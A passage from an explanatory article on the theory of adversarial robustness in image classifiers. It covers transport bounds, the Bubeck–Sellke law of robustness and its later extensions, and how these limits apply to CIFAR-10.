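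A bound of zero, like Yang and colleagues' argument, covers only a sample of images and does not prove that a robust classifier can be learned. Small changes in the distance between images can also have a large effect. An attacker can make images of a cat and a horse identical if they are exactly 2ε apart, but not if they are slightly further apart. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a formal example in which the lowest possible error jumps as the data distribution changes gradually.

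### Smooth fitting needs many more parameters

Even if a robust classifier exists, a network may be too small to represent it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level. For inputs with d values, scaled to a length of about 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

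$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes about nd, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nd is about 154 million. A model with only 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55.

The proof again uses concentration. A function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs, so it rarely matches random labels of +1 and −1. The probability that one fixed function fits n such labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least nd/L².

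The law sets a size requirement for robustness but does not rule it out, since a smooth fit with about nd parameters exists. It also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cited Rice and colleagues' early-stopping results as a practical example. Bubeck and Sellke speculated that robust ImageNet models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as the networks of the time. Size is not the only obstacle, since in the 2024 scaling study a smaller CIFAR-10 network trained on more images beat a larger one trained with the same amount of compute.

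Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved a version of the law of robustness for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, up to a logarithmic factor. With three layers, the law can fail unless the weights are bounded. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the requirement of about nd parameters to classifiers that must give stable, confident answers. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, showed that the original bound holds under a weaker form of concentration, but only while the number of parameters is not too large compared with n. Beyond that point the bound weakens, so a smooth fit may need only about n√d parameters. Without any concentration assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a bound that grows like n^(1/d), which is barely above 1 for CIFAR-10.

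### Which limits apply to photographs

None of the 2019 theorems rules out a classifier that withstands nearly all changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The concentration theorems apply only if images are far more spread out than photographs are. Tsipras and colleagues proved a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but only for an artificial task. The computational explanation is still possible, but it too has been proved only for artificial data.

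The transport bound holds for real images. Once the attacker's budget is large enough to turn images of different classes into the same image, every classifier must fail on some of them. A perfect score may be out of reach even at a budget of 8/255, because some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer clearly show their original class. Shafahi and colleagues called the question in their title ill-posed, because every task has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.
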